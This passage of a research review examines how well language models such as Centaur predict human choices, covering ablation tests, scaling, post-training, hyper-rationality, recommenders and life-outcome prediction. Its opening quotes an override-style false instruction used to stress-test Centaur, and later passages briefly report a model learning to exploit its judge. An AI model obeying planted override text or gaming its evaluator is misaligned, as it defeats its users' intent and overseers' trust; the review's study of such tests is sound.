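Liu and Ding argue that a model which really follows a task should fail when it no longer has the information needed to do it. They took the four tasks on which Centaur had done best, including the one about trees, and altered the text in three ways. In one condition they deleted the instructions but kept the description of each trial. In another they deleted everything except the keys that the participant had pressed. In the last, they replaced the instructions with a false one, which began "You must always output the character J when you see the token" and went on to name the brackets that precede every key press. It added that this rule overrode all others. (Some press accounts describe the false instruction as "choose option A", which makes it sound like an ordinary instruction to a participant.)

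Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks without the instructions and with the false instruction, and on two of the four when given only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But they also found that on every task Centaur did significantly better with the original text than in any altered condition, so it was using at least some of the information they removed.

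The result without instructions is weak evidence for their conclusion. In the trial text, the participant rejects a leafy tree in the North garden and would have earned 50 points by planting it. A person who read twenty such trials could work out the rules and predict the next key fairly well. Reading the instructions closely would also have done little to improve Centaur's predictions during training, because the trials in Psych-101 are usually enough to identify the experiment.

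The result with keys alone also has a simple explanation. If a participant presses J on 80% of trials, a program that just counts key presses will soon give J a probability of 80%, without any information about the gardens. It will score about 0.50, which is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56. Because past choices carry this much information, a model can do well without instructions even if it would use them when given.

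Centaur's success with the false instruction is harder for its defenders to explain. A model that used the instruction to predict choices would give the I key almost no probability, so every press of I would badly lower its score. Centaur couldn't have beaten the specialised models on all four tasks if it had predicted this way. Its defenders could reply that the transcript soon shows the participant pressing I, so a good predictor would stop expecting that participant to obey the instruction. Centaur's predictions for the first few trials, before the transcript contradicts the instruction, would help settle this, but the published scores are averages that don't show these trials separately.

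The false instruction also reads more like an order to the model than a description of what a participant heard. In a fairer test, researchers could ask half of a group of real participants to earn as many points as possible in the gardens and the other half to earn as few as possible, then check whether Centaur's first predictions differ between the groups. This would test the effect of changing a detail that matters, but it would need new human data.

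### What past choices give away

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, separated the information about the task from the history of choices. Like Liu and Ding, they found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when its prompt didn't include the task. When they removed the history instead, Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks. They conclude that much of its advantage comes from the way each choice depends on earlier ones.

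In their paper on Centaur, Binz and colleagues estimated the best score any model could reach in two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between money now and money later. Centaur scored well above this supposed limit, because the estimate left out the information in a person's earlier choices. When they had Centaur predict each choice without the earlier ones, it only matched the specialised models and got about halfway to the limit. In these experiments, then, Centaur's whole advantage over the specialised models came from using the participant's earlier choices.

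Whether that is a shortcut depends on how Centaur uses the history. If a woman has turned down five risky gambles in a row, predicting that she will turn down the sixth uses something true about her. Most digital twins lacked this ability to tell individuals apart in new tasks. If Centaur uses only her tendency to press the same key twice, it is predicting from a motor habit. A record that includes the gambles allows both kinds of inference, while a bare list of keys allows little beyond the second.

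*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) is the largest test of this so far. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 by nearly the same method and tested the effect of removing information in 27 experiments, compared with four each for Xie and Zhu and for Liu and Ding. In the most revealing condition, they kept the participant's choices and the layout of the text but replaced the contents of the trials with placeholders. For example, a tree would still appear and the participant would still press J, but the text would no longer give the tree's leafiness or the points. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance.

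The models therefore weren't relying only on the choices and the layout. But the 75.7% may exaggerate how much they relied on the contents. A model that lost the contents but still used the choices sensibly should do at least as well as chance. These models did worse, which suggests that the unfamiliar placeholders also confused them. The same problem affects Xie and Zhu's result, because Centaur had hardly any practice at predicting choices without a history.

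Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials, which avoids giving the models strange text. Shuffling worsened predictions in a task where a participant's responses determined what came next, but not in one where the trials were independent of each other. A model that only tracked the pattern of key presses would probably have predicted worse in both. All of this evidence fits poorly with the idea that such models ignore the task, but it comes from Oh and Gobet's models rather than Centaur, and the shuffling test covered only two experiments.

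Centaur can learn about a person only from a single session. Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Centaur*, point out that Psych-101 doesn't link the same participant across different tasks. Centaur can learn that somebody who rejected the last three trees will probably reject the next, but it can't learn from this data whether such a person also avoids risky lotteries. Asano and colleagues assembled 261,551 decisions by 591 people in 12 tasks and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. It predicted new participants' choices better than Centaur did. Some of that lead may come from training on those 12 tasks. Testing the model with another participant's record in place of the person's own would show how much of the lead comes from information about that person.

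### Memory without human limits

Other critics looked for situations where Centaur behaves as no person would. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue that it lacks the most basic limits of human cognition and behaves in wildly implausible ways when an experiment is changed in simple ways or the instructions are absurd. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that in the team's tests, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's.

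In a digit-span test, participants hear a list of digits and repeat it, and most people start to fail at around seven. A language model like Centaur could show superhuman memory on this test because it can copy the whole list from its prompt. Psych-101 includes digit-span data, so Centaur was trained on examples of people failing on lists of ordinary length, but this doesn't guarantee that it will predict failure on much longer ones.

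This criticism is about prediction as much as explanation. If Centaur predicts that a participant will repeat a hundred digits, it is wrong, because most people can't remember that many. The error shows that Centaur can fit the results of an experiment without having learned the human limitation behind them. Tests with absurd instructions are weaker evidence, since we can't measure how far a prediction is off without knowing what real participants would do.

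Binz and colleagues used Centaur to predict how long people take to respond, but Centaur didn't produce any times itself. They measured how evenly it spread its probabilities over the options and assumed that people take longer when the spread is more even. The share of variation explained was 0.87 for Centaur, 0.75 for Llama and 0.77 for the specialised models. This seems to contradict the finding about reaction times, but Centaur could do well on this test by capturing which choices are hard, without capturing how fast people can move. The figures also depend on the analysis, and in the preprint, which didn't use logarithms of the times, they were 0.58, 0.40 and 0.38. Both sets of figures include variation that the statistical method attributes to groupings in the data, some of which may come from some people simply being slower than others.

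Bowers and colleagues add that even a perfectly human-like Centaur would offer little theoretical insight, an objection similar to Orr and colleagues'. Binz and colleagues' best answer is the example mentioned earlier, where they used Centaur to improve an interpretable model. Participants chose between two products after seeing whether four experts of differing reliability had rated each one well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, suggested that people pick the product with more good ratings and follow the most reliable expert if there is a tie. This rule scored 181.7 on a measure of misfit, where lower is better, compared with 72.5 for Centaur. Binz and colleagues then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In all of them, people had picked the product with fewer good ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A formula that weighs both the number of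 good ratings and the experts' reliability scored 71.7, as good as Centaur, and is easy to understand.

### Whether Centaur needed its training

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* tested other recent language models on the two-step spaceship task, which has been important to the claims about Centaur. None had special training on the task, but each could look up how it works. Their predictions came close to Centaur's, and some of the differences were not statistically significant.

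*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* takes this as further evidence that a good fit doesn't show human-like processing, and proposes judging such systems on their generality and how closely their structure resembles human cognition, as well as on performance. The ability of ordinary language models to predict human choices this well from a description of the task could also mean that they have already learned a good deal about how people learn from rewards. Alternatively, their training data may have covered this particular task, which psychologists have written about for more than a decade. Using the magic carpet version of the task wouldn't rule that out, because that version is also in the published literature.

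The developers' later paper, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), reports how Centaur performed on new tasks from a larger successor to Psych-101, though it doesn't address the tests with altered instructions. Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (standard error 0.10). The gain is small by the usual conventions, with a plausible range of about 0.08 to 0.48. Even so, an improvement on new tasks makes it hard to argue that Centaur only learned the peculiarities of its 160 training experiments.

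It doesn't refute Xie and Zhu, because a model that had learned only habits common to many experiments, such as repeating the last choice or switching after a loss, would also improve on tasks it had never seen. Oh and Gobet found less transfer in their smaller models. They compared fourteen fine-tuned models with the best model without fine-tuning, a version of Qwen with 14 billion parameters. This was a hard test, because most of the fourteen were much smaller than that Qwen model. All fourteen still beat it on familiar experiments, but only three did on eighteen new ones.

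## What pretraining, scale and post-training do to prediction

Before Centaur's developers fine-tuned Llama, it predicted people's choices in psychology experiments almost as well as the specialised formulas did. This ability must have come from its training on ordinary text, which may have taught it something about people or just how to continue a sequence. Comparing models that differ in a known way, such as how much computing power they were trained with, gives some evidence about where the ability comes from.

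### Training on more text

Ziems and colleagues compared 85 models with the same design, trained on the same collection of web text. They had 0.2 billion to 12 billion parameters, and the computing power used to train them varied by a factor of 100. None had been post-trained.

The models predicted how narrow demographic groups in 17 countries and territories answered the World Values Survey, and what participants in the Psych-101 experiments chose next. They also used people's earlier answers in Americans' Changing Lives, a study that has followed the same adults since 1986, to predict their answers in its 2019 wave.

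On all three, prediction error fell steadily as computing power increased. A straight line relating the logarithm of the error to the logarithm of computing power accounted for 85% of the variation in error for opinions (an r² of 0.85), 97% for laboratory choices and 88% for the later-life answers. These percentages measure how regular the improvement was, not how large it was. A series of models whose errors fell from 1.00 to 0.99 to 0.98 would also have an r² close to 1.

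Next-word training on web text therefore improved prediction even without human answers to learn from. To see what kind of knowledge mattered, Ziems and colleagues compared the errors of 35 larger open base models with their scores on general tests. Models that did well on tests of everyday common sense made smaller errors about Canadians' opinions (correlations of −0.78 and −0.73). The correlation with programming skill was much weaker (−0.38). This suggests that the models draw on knowledge of how people usually think, such as the knowledge of groups in the umbrella example. But these 35 models differ in many ways, so the correlations are weaker evidence than the controlled comparison.

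### Where scale helps less

The larger models' general ability explained 60% of the variation in how well they predicted people in Canada, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan. Ziems and colleagues counted how often a sample of web text mentioned each place's ten largest cities. General ability tracked prediction more closely in places whose cities were mentioned more often (a rank correlation of 0.8). A model whose general ability improves doesn't necessarily get better at predicting people whom its training text rarely mentions.

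In the controlled comparison, predictions for Myanmar did improve with computing power. Ziems and colleagues estimate that 83 times as much could bring the remaining error, 0.48 on their measure, close to zero. That looks too optimistic, because it extends a straight line down to zero. Under the power law they use for their results, each doubling of computing power removes the same proportion of the error, so the error never reaches zero. If their slope of −0.25 is the exponent of that law, 83 times the computing power would reduce the error to about 0.16.

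Scale didn't improve predictions of some laboratory behaviour either. Larger models were steadily better at predicting players of slot-machine games in which each machine had its own fixed odds, but not when the machines' payouts were related, so that a player could learn about one machine from another. In several other experiments, including one on risky choices, lower error hardly increased the number of correct guesses, and larger models still failed to match people's aversion to risk. This may be partly because a person's attitude to risk can change between sessions, which limits how well any model can predict their choices.

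Fine-tuning results make it less likely that scale helped so little on some experiments only because the models lacked practice. Ziems and colleagues fine-tuned models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Psych-101 and retested them on five of the experiments where scale had helped least. Larger models still did no better than smaller ones on four of the five, though they did do better on two comparison experiments. This evidence is limited because even an 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards.

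Forecasts of later life improved steadily but very slowly as computing power increased. The best open model got 65% of the 2019 answers right. Ziems and colleagues estimate that another 5 points would take over 1,000 times as much computing power, and that accuracy would never exceed about 77%. Eight years passed between the last two survey waves, and more web text would not show which participants fell ill or lost a husband in that time.

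### From base model to assistant

Post-training seems to make models worse at predicting what people choose, though it generally makes them more useful. Binz and colleagues tested this on Psych-201, their successor to Psych-101. Psych-201 contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. They compared each base model, drawn from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, with its post-trained versions.

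The post-trained versions gave lower probabilities to what people did than their base models did. The average difference (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for models tuned to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. These effects are small, but the base model predicted better in almost every direct comparison.

The gap has also grown. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it was 0.02 in version 2, 0.04 in version 2.5, 0.13 in version 3 and 0.16 in version 3.5. Qwen's base models improved over the same period, so post-training was undoing more of what the models had learned from text. These figures cover only one developer, and the gap may have changed differently for others.

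A simpler explanation is that post-trained models are overconfident. Suppose 60% of participants press A, and a base model gives A a probability of 60%. Its average negative log-likelihood is 0.67. If post-training raises that probability to 95%, the score worsens to 1.23, because the model now gives B a probability of only 5% when 40% of participants press it. Accuracy stays at 60%, because the model still rates A as the more likely choice.

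Binz and colleagues therefore checked accuracy, which depends only on a model's best guess. The post-trained models were less accurate too, so post-training must have changed some of their best guesses as well as their confidence. Overconfidence can't explain the whole gap, then, but it could still explain much of it. Researchers could find out how much by making the post-trained models' probabilities less extreme and scoring them again.

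### When post-training helps

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) found that the effect of post-training on prediction depends on the situation. The study compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games, such as haggling over a price or deciding whether to trust a seller. The base model's predictions correlated better with people's decisions in 213 of 235 comparisons.

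The result reversed when people made a single decision. Post-trained models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. The same reversal occurred within the bargaining games, where post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round and base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

Shapira and colleagues think that post-training moves a model's predictions towards what people ought to do. In a game played once, this is often a reasonable guide to what people actually do. People's choices in those games had a correlation of 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, in which neither player could do better by changing strategy alone. The post-trained models' predictions were closer to the equilibrium than the base models'. After a few rounds of a repeated game, people start to punish a greedy offer or stop believing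 a seller who lied. The people who rate a chatbot's answers may not reward that sort of behaviour.

Shapira and colleagues acknowledge another possible reason for the reversal. Textbooks are full of one-shot games, and post-training may reinforce the textbook answer. Either way, post-training can't simply have damaged the models' general abilities, or they would have lost every comparison.

### Asking for percentages

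The largest apparent exception comes from *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), which tested 45 models on predicting group answers from 20 datasets. A score of 0 means a model did no better than giving every option the same probability, and 100 means a perfect match with the distribution of human answers. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 13.3, and its instruction-tuned version scored 27.6. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

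But Hu and colleagues obtained the two kinds of prediction differently. They took the base models' predictions from next-word probabilities, but asked the instruction-tuned models to write out percentages, such as "Option A: 30%, Option B: 70%". A post-trained model that would always choose A itself may still write that 30% of people would. So some knowledge of people seems to remain after post-training even when the probabilities of the model's answers no longer reflect it. Telling the model to predict a human isn't enough to make those probabilities reflect it again. When Shapira and colleagues did that but still used next-word probabilities, base models predicted people better in 105 comparisons and post-trained models in 3.

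Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people agree and worsened them on questions that divide people. Hu and colleagues trace this to tuned models following the instructions better, which helps, but giving less varied answers, which hurts. Extra reasoning didn't help, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly lower (39.5) when it could reason before answering.

This difference in method also limits what anyone can say about the leading commercial models. Researchers can't repeat the Psych-201 comparison on them because the companies don't release the base versions. They mostly test these models by prompting, as Hu and colleagues did. Post-training may have reduced Claude's or GPT's predictive accuracy as much as it reduced Qwen's, or more, but nobody outside the companies can measure the effect. Post-training clearly doesn't prevent good forecasts of groups, since GPT-4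 had already been through it when it matched people's pooled forecasts of survey experiments.

### Adding facts about the person

Binz and colleagues also tried to improve predictions by telling the models about each participant. They put a short interview before the transcript, with questions such as "What is your age?" and the participant's answers. Depending on the study, the interview also covered gender, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire scores.

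It made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 (slightly worse) to d = 0.02 (slightly better). Base models gained no more than instruction-tuned ones, so post-training doesn't explain this. The result was the same in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

This is less at odds with the large gains from two-hour interviews than it seems. Age and education are weak predictors of how somebody plays a slot-machine game, and demographics added little even in the survey studies. The transcripts also contained the person's earlier choices. After thirty rounds, those choices show how cautious a participant is, and adding that she is 35 may not improve the prediction. Testing predictions of only each participant's first choice would show whether the personal facts help when there is no earlier behaviour to use.

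### Expecting people to be too rational

Many people prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $50 on average, so someone who always maximises the average payout would take it. A model that predicts these people will gamble makes an error called hyper-rationality, which the digital twins also made.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested leading models from spring 2024 on 9,831 choices of this kind. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the higher average payout. People's real choices correlated at only 0.48 with that rule, and at 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions.

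Part of the contrast arises because the models gave the same answer every time when they reasoned step by step, so each forecast was effectively 0% or 100%, while real people were divided. But the models still leaned towards the rule when Liu and colleagues asked them what proportion of people would choose each option. Without the reasoning, their predictions were less rational but not reliably more human. GPT-4-Turbo, for example, sometimes seemed to ignore the probabilities altogether.

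When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers matched people's actual choices more closely than its predictions for people did. So the model had some way of representing less rational choices, but didn't use it to predict what people would choose.

People make a similar mistake about each other. In a second test, participants saw which sweets someone had picked and judged how much that person liked one of them. Picking a red sweet over a blue and a green one together, for instance, suggests a strong liking for red. People's judgments almost exactly fitted the assumption that others choose rationally, and GPT-4o's rankings had a correlation of 0.97 with theirs. Inferring what someone wants from what they do is a form of theory of mind. GPT-4o was better at interpreting people's choices as other people do than at predicting those choices.

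Newer work mostly measures what models choose for themselves. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when the gamble was worth more on average than the sure option and 3% of the time when it was worth less. The figures for the older GPT-4o-mini were 83% and 54%. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) also found that reasoning models maximise expected gains unless instructed otherwise.

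*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 Americans. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of a perfect maximiser, while the conversational models' choices correlated at below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people, and the highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42. But the study used variations on only three pairs of gambles, and people's choices on these differ unusually widely from a maximiser's.

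### Where hyper-rationality might come from

Liu and colleagues suggest that editors remove mistakes and bad reasoning from much of the text models learn from. They also suggest that human raters, who help train chatbots, may reward the behaviour they expect of others rather than how people actually behave. Binz and colleagues suggest instead that training that rewards correct answers may overwrite the shortcuts and biases a base model has learned.

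The last explanation fits the evidence best. Ge and colleagues compared open models that differed mainly in their later training, and those trained for mathematical reasoning behaved much more like maximisers. Edited text can't explain that difference, though it may make all models somewhat too rational.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like rather than more rational answers in tasks about preferences, but often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs, such as judging how likely something is. Post-trained models can also predict better than base models despite being hyper-rational, as they did on Shapira's lotteries. This may be because a model that overestimates how often people take the better gamble still predicts more accurately than one that can't tell which gamble is better.

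### Choosing, predicting and playing the assistant

Asking a chatbot whether it would take the $40 tests its own choices, whereas asking what Maria would do tests its predictions. A model can predict Maria well even if it would choose differently, just as a careful driver can predict that her brother will speed. So although the newer gambling studies show that reasoning models don't behave like people, they don't show that these models would mispredict people.

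*S1CogBench* (2026) separately tested how well models made choices and how well they predicted people's choices. In one task, players could reveal hidden parts of a tree of rewards. A Qwen model revealed nearly everything and earned more than any other open model, but its predictions of human players were worse than giving every option the same probability (a negative log-likelihood of 2.46, against 1.63). In another task, the model that earned the most was also the best open model at predicting people. A model's skill at a task therefore does not reliably show how well it can predict people doing that task.

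The reverse inference also fails. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) points out that a model might make the same choices as people for different reasons. Its predictions could then fail when the situation changes.

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, fair and correct, and this training can affect a model's answers when a researcher asks it to be someone else. In an example from *Sparks of Rationality*, a model asked to show fear works out that gambling is the rational choice, but avoids it because the user wants fear. A frightened person may never have done that calculation, so the model and the person could behave differently when the stakes change.

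Other kinds of post-training don't have this effect. Fine-tuning on human choices made Centaur better at predicting people. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) compared two ways of training a model to produce the next remark in a conversation. Training the model to assign high probability to what the person actually said improved its predictions, and human evaluators preferred the remarks it produced. When training instead rewarded remarks that a judge rated highly, the model learned to exploit the judge.

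## Predicting real-life behaviour from records

Most of the predictions so far concerned answers and choices that researchers had asked for. Shops, websites and governments also keep records of everyday life, such as what people buy, post and earn. Some predictions from these records are easy. A phone that has spent the last thirty nights at one address will probably be there tonight, and a system can predict this without knowing why its owner sleeps there. It is much harder to predict how well a nine-year-old will be doing at school six years later.

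### How a recommender predicts a purchase

A recommender is the software that an online shop or video site uses to choose what to show each customer. A simple kind looks for people with similar records. Suppose Maria has bought a bird guide, rain boots and a flask, and the shop has three other customers:

| Customer | Purchases | Products shared with Maria | Different products between the two | Similarity |
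|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | Bird guide, boots, binoculars | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ruth | Flask, headphones, speaker | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Tom | Boots, binoculars, headphones | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The similarity between two customers is the number of products they have both bought divided by the number of different products that either has bought. The recommender then scores each product Maria doesn't own by adding up its buyers' similarities to her. Binoculars score 0.7 (Dan and Tom), headphones 0.4 (Ruth and Tom) and the speaker 0.2, so the recommender predicts binoculars. Binoculars and headphones have two buyers each, so a rule that always picks the most popular product couldn't have chosen between them.

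Larger systems often give each customer and each product a short list of numbers. To score a product for a customer, the system multiplies each number in the customer's list by the matching number in the product's list and adds the results. If Maria's numbers are 0.9 and 0.1 and the binoculars' are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is 0.74. Her score for a speaker with 0.1 and 0.9 is 0.18. The system adjusts the numbers until the purchases people made get high scores. No one assigns the numbers meanings in advance. Many newer recommenders also use the order of purchases, much as language models use the order of words.

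None of these steps needs a stated belief or desire, so recommenders are the clearest case of prediction without an evident model of minds. But the learned numbers may reflect something about people. In the example, the first number would be high for anyone who buys outdoor equipment, and a lasting taste for the outdoors is close to what we usually call a want. Another number might rise when a customer has a baby or gets a better job. Each of these numbers links many past purchases to many future ones, like the intermediate states that Whiten took as a sign of mind-reading in animals.

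But the numbers only summarise behaviour, so they don't distinguish people who did the same thing for different reasons. If Maria buys a pram for her sister, the recommender may start suggesting nappies. If she reads that the binoculars break easily, her score for them stays the same until somebody's purchases change.

### Language models trained on posts and purchases

A language model can use the names of products, so it may connect a bird guide with binoculars even if no customer has bought both. In *HumanLLM*, Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five small open models on material from Reddit, Twitter, Blogger and Amazon. A larger model first turned each user's posts into a profile, descriptions of situations, and questions about what the user did, thought and felt, and why.

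In the purchase test, a model received a person's profile and earlier purchases and had to pick out, from a list of 20 products, the one the person had bought. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time. The five models scored between 10% and 17% before fine-tuning and between 29% and 37% afterwards, compared with 26% for GPT-4o.

Lei and colleagues compared HumanLLM only with other language models, so their results don't show that it predicts purchases better than a simple recommender. The 19 wrong products were a random sample from the catalogue, so most were probably unpopular and unrelated to anything the customer had bought. Picking the best-selling product, or the one most like the customer's last purchase, might therefore have done well. A harder test would use wrong options that were popular and similar to the product the customer actually bought.

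The researchers trained a version of Qwen only on the profiles, situations and questions about users' actions, thoughts and reasons, and its score on purchases rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. When they trained it instead on writing, commenting and choosing products, which included practice at predicting purchases, it scored 32.0%. This suggests that almost all the improvement came from the second set of tasks, and that learning why people act as they do made little difference.

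The questions about users' actions and thoughts had eight possible answers. The fine-tuned models chose the right one 7% to 15% of the time, about as often as random guessing would (12.5%). Before fine-tuning, the models scored only 2% to 8%, so far below chance that something must have drawn them to the wrong answers. Seven language models had written the wrong answers, and four of them, including GPT-4o, also took the test, so a model may have chosen answers that resembled its own. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that the models can't predict people, and the improvement may only show that fine-tuning taught them what real users' answers look like.

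Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Individuals from Macro Social Signals*, trained a small model on the behaviour of crowds in prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price of a bet reflects how likely the traders think the event is. The model forecast these prices by naming groups of traders, predicting how each group would interpret the news and react to the others, and combining the results. The researchers report that it was competitive with similar methods at simulating particular users, even though it was not trained on any individual's data. Unlike a recommender, this model writes out what people believe. But its training rewarded the format of its answers and the accuracy of its prices, so it could also have earned rewards with a false account of the traders.

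### The Fragile Families Challenge

*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the best-known test of whether researchers can predict people's lives, held in 2017. The test used data from a study of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. The study had followed the families since the children were born, through interviews, tests and home visits.

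The organisers gave participants 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the child's life from birth to age nine. Participants also saw six outcomes at age fifteen for half the families and had to predict them for the rest: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the family had been evicted, how much material hardship it faced, and whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

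The organisers scored the predictions with R², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, a score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than it would be from predicting the average for everyone.

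Complex methods improved little on a simple model with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, her education and marital status at the birth, and the outcome (or something close to it) at age nine. This model was only slightly worse than the best submission and beat many of the others. Even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the actual outcomes, and the teams tended to make their largest errors on the same families.

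Machine learning has improved since 2017, but a much larger follow-up study found that most outcomes were even less predictable. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Outcomes* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) used data on the same families to predict 484 outcomes, with up to 15,160 models trained for each. The median R² was 0.03. For 31% of the outcomes, the selected method did no better than predicting the average.

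Cantrell and colleagues also compared each winning method with a regression on the single best predictor alone. The median gain in R² was 0.01, and only 0.06 among the most predictable tenth of outcomes. The gain was larger for height at fifteen, where the child's sex alone gave an R² of 0.33 and the complex method reached 0.62, but the simple model also reached 0.62 when they added the child's height percentile at age nine. Their results so far come from half the sample, and they used conventional machine learning rather than language models, which might do better.

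### Treating a life as a text

Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2024) argued in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* that more detailed data would make individual lives much easier to predict. Their model, life2vec, uses Danish government records of jobs, income, homes and hospital visits. They turned each event into a short "sentence" of codes, so a person's records from 2008 to 2015 became a kind of text. The model learned from the records of about 3.3 million people by filling in hidden codes, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words. It arranged 100 income levels in the right order without being told what the codes meant.

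Savcisens and colleagues then tested how well life2vec predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the following four years. It scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between predicted and actual yes-or-no outcomes. This was 11% better than the baselines, which included insurers' life tables and older neural networks. A correlation of 0.41 accounts for about 17% of the variation in an outcome. That is close to the best result for grades in the Fragile Families Challenge, although the tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

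The model did worse at predicting how people would answer ten questions about how outgoing they were. It beat an older kind of neural network by a statistically significant margin on only four of them, and on one it was no better than random guessing. Its predictions of death also missed risks that couldn't be seen in the records. Among five people who died despite very low predicted risks, two had accidents, two had cancer and one had a heart attack. The model covers only eight years in one country. Its success at predicting death is also poor evidence of social understanding, because most deaths are not choices.

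A newer model predicts more of what people do. Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSentence*, wrote out the lives of 65,606 people from the German Socio-Economic Panel as lists of events in ordinary words, and fine-tuned a language model with 24 billion parameters on most of them. Given somebody's life up to some point, it had to predict the next recorded event, such as a marriage, a new job or a diagnosis:

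| | LifeSentence | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Correct type and age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Average error in age when the type was correct | 1.15 years | 1.78 years |

The language model was much better at predicting when an event would happen, but only slightly better at predicting what it would be. Many events also follow a timetable. In the German data, the start of military service is almost always followed by its end. When the records didn't show an early retirement, the researchers recorded retirement at age 67, so a model could get some retirements right by learning that rule. The model may also have learned stereotypes from its general training text. It predicts a single future for each person, without a reliable estimate of how likely that future is.

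Predictions of scientists' careers can also look impressive when they mostly carry over past success. A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each. The number can't ordinarily fall, so anyone who predicts that it will be at least 20 in five years will be right. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) calls this "illusory predictability", because the forecast reveals little about what the scientist will do next.

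### Why lives are hard to predict

*Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) lists three possible explanations for the poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge: scientists may understand child development less well than they thought, a few thousand families may be too few for machine learning, or the outcomes may be inherently unpredictable.

For *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks*, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2023) interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children's grades were far from the best model's predictions. They divide the prediction error into irreducible error and learning error. Suppose a group of children have identical records, but half get a grade average of 2 and half get 4. The best prediction for all of them is 3, which has an average squared error of 1. This error is irreducible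 because no method can separate the children using the same records. A model that predicts 2.5 has an average squared error of 1.25, and the extra 0.25 is learning error, which a better method or more data could remove.

The interviews revealed several sources of irreducible error. Some important events happened after the records ended. A girl called Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died and she later dropped out of school. Charles, who attended an online school, had a predicted grade average of 3.15 but got 1.75. That term he had moved to the basement to study, and he often played video games there. His grades recovered after his mother made him come back upstairs.

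Other circumstances existed at the time but weren't in the records. Lola did better than predicted (3.75 against 3.04), perhaps because an elderly neighbour looked after her before school and her grandparents gave her an address near a better school. The survey also measured some things too crudely. At age nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four options. Many children may have chosen that option, but Hennessey's mother sometimes threw her out of the house or called the police. Her predicted average was 2.71, and she got 1.25.

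Collecting more information about each family would reduce this kind of error but could make learning harder. Even with 1,000 variables, a model that considers each variable and each pair of variables has 500,500 quantities to estimate, and the teams had 2,121 families to learn from. Adding more families would reduce the learning error, but the teams still wouldn't have known that Charles was about to move to the basement. Illness and bereavement caused the same problem for the language models that forecast older Americans' survey answers.

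A system's failure to predict how lives turn out is therefore only weak evidence that it lacks social understanding. Someone who understood Charles perfectly at age nine would not have predicted the basement either. It would be fairer to tell a system about a later event, such as the death of Bella's father, and ask how it would affect her. Even then, chance would limit how accurate the answer could be. The low scores do make it harder to claim that the complex models had discovered much about the families, since a model using four variables predicted nearly as well.

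Researchers had published more than 750 journal articles using data that turned out to predict so little, which Salganik and colleagues describe as a wider puzzle. One possible explanation is that understanding doesn't always lead to accurate predictions about individuals. A sociologist can correctly explain why poverty lowers grades on average without being able to predict which poor children will do well.

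Sometimes records lack information about what people want. Cantrell and colleagues cite research by Sivak and colleagues (2026) in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than government records covering far more people. The survey did better largely because it asked people whether they intended to have children.

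## Story tests of reasoning about beliefs and intentions
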